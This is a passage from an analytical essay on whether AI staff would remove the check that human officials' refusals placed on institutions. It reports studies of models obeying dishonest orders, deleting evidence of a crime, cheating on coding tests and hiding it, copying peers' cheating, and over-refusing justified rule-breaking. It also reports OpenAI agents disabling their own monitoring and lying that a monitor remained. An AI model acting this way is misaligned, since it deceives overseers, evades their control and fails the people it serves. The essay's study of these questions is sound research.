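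The Australians who challenged Robodebt are harder to fit into this account, because the government did not need anything from them. Describing a court order as their leverage over the government would not solve the problem, because if every successful protest counts as proof of leverage, the claim that resistance needs leverage is true by definition and explains nothing.

The cases differ in where the leverage came from. The strikers who helped defeat Kapp in 1920 withheld their work. British pensioners benefited from other people's votes, and Robodebt's opponents relied on judges whom the government was willing to obey. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If that happens, strikes would probably lose their force before votes and court orders did.

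## What changes when AI replaces the staff

Human staff ran every institution in the eight cases, even Robodebt, where few of them could still judge an individual case. Researchers disagree about whether replacing staff with AI would continue the trend Weber described or break with it. The answer depends mostly on how much the staff, and the institutions' need for them, restrained those institutions.

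### Continuation or break

Some readers of Kulveit and colleagues objected that people have long been losing power to governments and corporations. Companies already get around laws, and even a large majority of voters cannot reliably make a government close a particular data centre, because courts and procedures protect its owner. On this view, institutions never served people especially well, although people grew richer under them, and AI continues an old process by giving the same institutions better means of doing what they already did.

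The opposing view is that a century of experience with bureaucracy is of little use for predicting what happens if AI can do the work, because AI would remove the limits that human staff imposed. Bureaucracies could do only what their staff could think of and were willing to carry out. They also had to keep the staff alive and reasonably content, and any employee might leak a secret or refuse an order.

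Both views can be true, since a trend can continue after a limit on it is removed. They differ on how much that limit mattered. The German policemen who refused to shoot saved almost nobody, and Chinese peasants starved even while the state depended on their labour. If these cases are typical, replacing people would change less than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But in 1920 officials and strikers helped bring down Kapp's government in four days.

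### How readily people and machines obey

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) directly compared human and machine obedience in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

Most of the experiments used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll in private, reports a number, and earns that many cents. Nobody can catch a false report. When people reported ten rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

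The dial is the closest of these to how institutions work, because ministers and executives usually set goals and leave the method to others. For example, an official can ask for more debt to be recovered without ever asking for false debts.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language telling someone else how to report the rolls. Other participants and GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, then acted as the agents. The human agents were paid a bonus for following the instructions. Both groups nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, 42 per cent of the people complied, compared with 93 per cent of the GPT-4 runs. In a second game, agents declared someone's earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. When instructed to declare nothing, 26 per cent of people and 61 per cent of GPT-4 runs complied.

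The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave people and machines each other's instructions. Three other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also mostly obeyed.

The researchers then added warnings to the instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair helped somewhat. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. This is discouraging for anyone running a large office, because someone would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and write a ban for it.

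The experiments probably overstate how often employees refuse, because the human agents risked losing only a small bonus, not a job, and no superior was watching. More than a quarter of them still cheated for a stranger.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with the models of late 2026, but several related tests suggest that a model's obedience now depends heavily on who built it.

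In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had each of 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found fraud, gone to confront the chief executive in the basement, and then written that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive then told the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

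Rivasseau ran the test ten times on each model. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve did so in at least half of their runs, and the other four never did. One of those four, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it had obeyed nearly every request to cheat at dice. A model may therefore refuse an obvious crime and still go along with a small fraud, and the welfare debts and hospital waiting lists involved far more small falsehoods than obvious crimes. The test had no human comparison, and some models may have recognised that the bank was fictional.

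A model's answers about what it would do can also be a poor guide to what it does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) gave models 200 written dilemmas, then programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the dishonest shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks. Two Claude 5.5 models never cheated in 240 attempts and told the user about the contradiction in 238 of them. The three models that did cheat clearly explained the problem in only 27 per cent of the runs in which they cheated.

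*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether models copy one another. Three agents worked alongside a fourth that stayed silent, posted an honest message or posted a dishonest one. The same two Claude models never cheated in any condition, and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45 per cent of the time when the fourth agent's message was honest and 98 per cent of the time when it was dishonest, which resembles the conformity Browning described among the policemen.

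These results suggest that machines need not always obey more than people do, and that their refusals would follow a different pattern. In a human workforce, a few people object and the rest keep working, but copies of one model might all comply or all refuse at once. A refusal by every copy would be more powerful than almost any strike, except that the office could switch to another company's model much faster than Kapp could have hired new officials.

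Buyers may also prefer models that don't refuse. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They tended to pick dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Building refusal in

Some developers try to train their models to refuse some orders. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic makes nearly the same historical argument as Kulveit and colleagues. People who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that check by doing the work of both. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic gives the order.

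Anthropic wants Claude to be able to decline a task openly, as a conscientious objector, but not to deceive the people in charge, sabotage their work or resist being corrected or shut down. For now, it also wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgment. This is a sensible precaution against false accusations. But the inspectors who found neglect in nursing homes relied on tip-offs from employees, and if Claude ran a home, it would not send them without authorisation.

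Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose a different standard in "Law-Following AI", a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should be loyal to their users only within the law, and should be designed to refuse illegal orders. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes "legal alignment", the study of whether and why AI agents should obey the law, as an emerging research field.

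An AI system that follows the law protects people only as well as the legislature and courts do. Such a system might have stopped Robodebt, because it would have had no career reason to ignore the government lawyers' early warning. But it would not have helped people in English workhouses, which Parliament had authorised, or Dutch parents while the highest court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. Nor would it have saved van der Lubbe, because the German cabinet changed the law to allow his execution.

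Both approaches also give developers unusual influence. Bovens and Zouridis found that automating student grants moved discretion from caseworkers to system designers. If millions of copies of a model staff offices around the world, a few people at one company decide what all of them will refuse to do. But customers can switch to another company's model, and a government can train its own without those refusals.

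### Following rules too strictly or too loosely

Good staff sometimes need to help people get around a bad rule. Chinese provincial officials did this when they released grain without telling Beijing, as did English guardians when they kept paying relief to people at home.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether AI models would help in such cases. They used a model to write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule, and screened out cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule. Some rules came from an authority with no right to impose them, some were unjust or absurd, and others were sound but had an obvious exception. In one case, a journalist wanted to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. A control group of requests involved fair rules that a model should uphold.

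Eighteen model versions from seven developers refused 75 per cent of the requests to break rules that did not deserve obedience. They usually recognised what was wrong with the rule, but this often did not affect whether they helped. They resemble Merton's official, who applies a rule after its purpose has gone. The exact figure is uncertain because another AI model graded the answers. A model working inside an agency may also behave differently from one that advises the public.

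Many models in Rivasseau's test broke the law for an employer, and many in *Blind Refusal* upheld bad rules against a user. In both cases, they sided with the party in authority against the weaker one. This may be a coincidence, since the two tests used different models and tasks, but it is what one would expect from systems that companies train to be reliable for paying customers.

Machine staff may also ignore restraints that their employer wants to keep. In October 2026 OpenAI described two of its agents that had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat system. It later treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent, while moving a program, removed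 the program's monitor so that the result would match an example, then falsely told the user that the monitor was still there.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not worked out whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The first explanation is less alarming, but an office could not rely on staff who behaved that way either. A human clerk who was told not to send messages during a search would be unlikely to think that the fire alarm should be off too.

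### Oil revenue and the need for taxpayers

Some states get most of their money from oil and need relatively little from their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite these rentier states as evidence of what happens when a state depends less on its people, though no state has yet replaced its workers with machines.

According to the rentier argument, a government that depends on taxes has a reason to offer taxpayers a say in return, because they can hide their income, work less or rebel. A government with oil money can raise revenue without their cooperation, so it can keep taxes low, spend enough to discourage complaint, and pay for a large police force.

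The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for income and location in the Middle East. He found some support for the effects of low taxes and security spending. He also found signs that oil wealth hinders democracy in another way, by doing less than industrial growth to move people into the kinds of work and education that tend to produce political demands.

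Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead. Weak institutions may keep a country from developing other industries, which makes it look dependent on oil, and may also keep it a dictatorship. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. Generally the countries did not, and some results suggested they became more democratic.

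In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Andersen and Ross argued that the long period hid a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry and received far more of it. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, they found that in the later decades oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democratic. This makes sense of the conflicting results, since the theory concerns how much money governments receive from oil rather than how much oil a country has. But the finding rests on a shorter period, in which many things besides oil changed.

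Another 2014 study, by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark, may be the most useful for thinking about AI. It covered 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resource revenue made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on existing democracies. Norway, for instance, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

There is some evidence that states respond less to people they depend on less, mainly where those people had little power to begin with. Established voting rights seem able to survive when a state stops depending on its citizens for revenue, as the British pensions of 1908 also suggest. But oil states still need soldiers, teachers and engineers, and a Norwegian government still relies on Norwegians to run the country. AI could remove the need for both taxpayers and staff, a combination no oil state has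 experienced.

### Davidson's objections

Even if institutions stopped needing most people, some people would still own the companies and govern the states. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay offered as rough notes, AI risk researcher Tom Davidson argues that these people would stay in control as long as AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers or users intend.

Davidson begins with the economy. People would lose their wages, but AI systems don't own the companies, so profits would still go to human shareholders, and capable AI could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, owners could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income heavily. He accepts that wealth would become very concentrated, because most people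 own little, but it would still belong to humans.

He thinks consumer spending would shape culture. AI might produce most films, news and arguments, but people would choose and pay for them, and those whom AI manipulated into harmful habits would visibly do worse than others.

Davidson's argument about the state is that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI is honest, it will warn them that they are about to lose control. They have strong reason to cooperate, and dealing with one another repeatedly makes this easier. Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

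He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might govern better while serving what they really want. He expects any problems to appear gradually, so people could respond with AI's help once they understood them better.

The cases offer some support for this last claim about delegation. Fixed pension rules, for example, treated old people better than poor law guardians had. But pensioners could still vote to change those rules. The disagreement is partly about values, because someone who cares only about good results will mind losing control much less than Weber did.

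### Competition and the question of whom AI serves

Jan Kulveit, the first author of the disempowerment paper, replied that Davidson had to say whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If the AI serves the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving decisions they had no part in. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Kulveit pointed out that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king lost control of the money long ago.

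Other commenters answered that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, so the comparison suggests an open struggle. The comparison still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is weak evidence that power can shift without anyone noticing.

Kulveit also thinks shareholders would be less secure than Davidson assumes. Property keeps its value only as far as a state is willing to enforce ownership. A pensioner who loses her pension today may go hungry because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she has no wages to live on. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend much more on the state keeping its promises.

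The most important reply is that competition can reduce the influence of people who supervise their AI. Suppose two investors each have $50 million. One checks her AI's decisions and earns 5 per cent a year, while the other lets his AI act freely and earns 10 per cent. After 30 years she has about $216 million and he has about $872 million. Her wealth has more than quadrupled, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to a fifth. If influence follows relative wealth, she has lost most of her influence by being cautious.

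Davidson answers that she could let an aligned AI act just as freely and still receive the profits. That is right if aligned systems perform as well as any others. Another of the paper's authors expects them to perform considerably worse. If so, companies may not use AI that serves its owners, even if they know how to build it. People might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich for life and leave the AI in charge afterwards.

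Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the paper's case and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, hundreds of executives and officials in rival countries have to agree, and each country needs to verify that the other's AI will do what was promised. That would require inspecting the other side's training data and code, which neither will allow. Like the law school deans, the executives and officials might all see the problem and still find it too risky to act alone. Davidson still thought this scenario less likely than the alternatives.

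On balance, Davidson has the stronger argument about whether every human would lose control, because the paper does not explain clearly how a handful of very powerful people with honest and obedient AI would all be pushed aside. This may be little comfort to everyone else. Most of the people whom institutions harmed in the eight cases had no influence over those in charge, and knowing that a human was still giving the orders would not have helped them.

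### Losing the skill to take the work back

Davidson's advice to deal with problems as they appear assumes that people can still take over the work. Australia's government could abandon income averaging because a slower method existed. An agency that has used AI for 20 years may have nobody who remembers the old method or has ever decided a case.

Skills can fade much faster than that. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help spot bowel growths that can become cancerous (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods,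 and a few months of data cannot show whether the decline would continue or how quickly practice would reverse it.

Some skills fade more than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. If this applies to offices, staff who supervise AI might remember how to fill in the forms long after losing the ability to tell when a decision was wrong. A human signature on each refusal would then protect patients even less than it does now.

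An institution can guard against losing human expertise by having people decide some cases without AI, much as airlines require pilots to practise in simulators. Written records help too, and AI could teach the work to newcomers. These measures cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so an organisation under pressure to cut costs is likely to drop them early.

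Weber thought the population could not replace its officials because it lacked their expertise. If AI did the officials' work, they would be unable to replace the AI for the same reason, and they might be unable to carry out a lawful order to remove it without closing the office.

### The dispute over ceding decisions

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that the debate was over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly believed that sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned against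 losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei's position depends on distinguishing AI that governs people from AI that does more of their work.

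All three executives run businesses that sell AI to do people's work, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September. Amodei's distinction is sound in principle, because a program can calculate a pension without deciding who deserves one. But a government can hand such decisions to a program without voting to, as Australia's did when Robodebt removed the officers who had checked each case.
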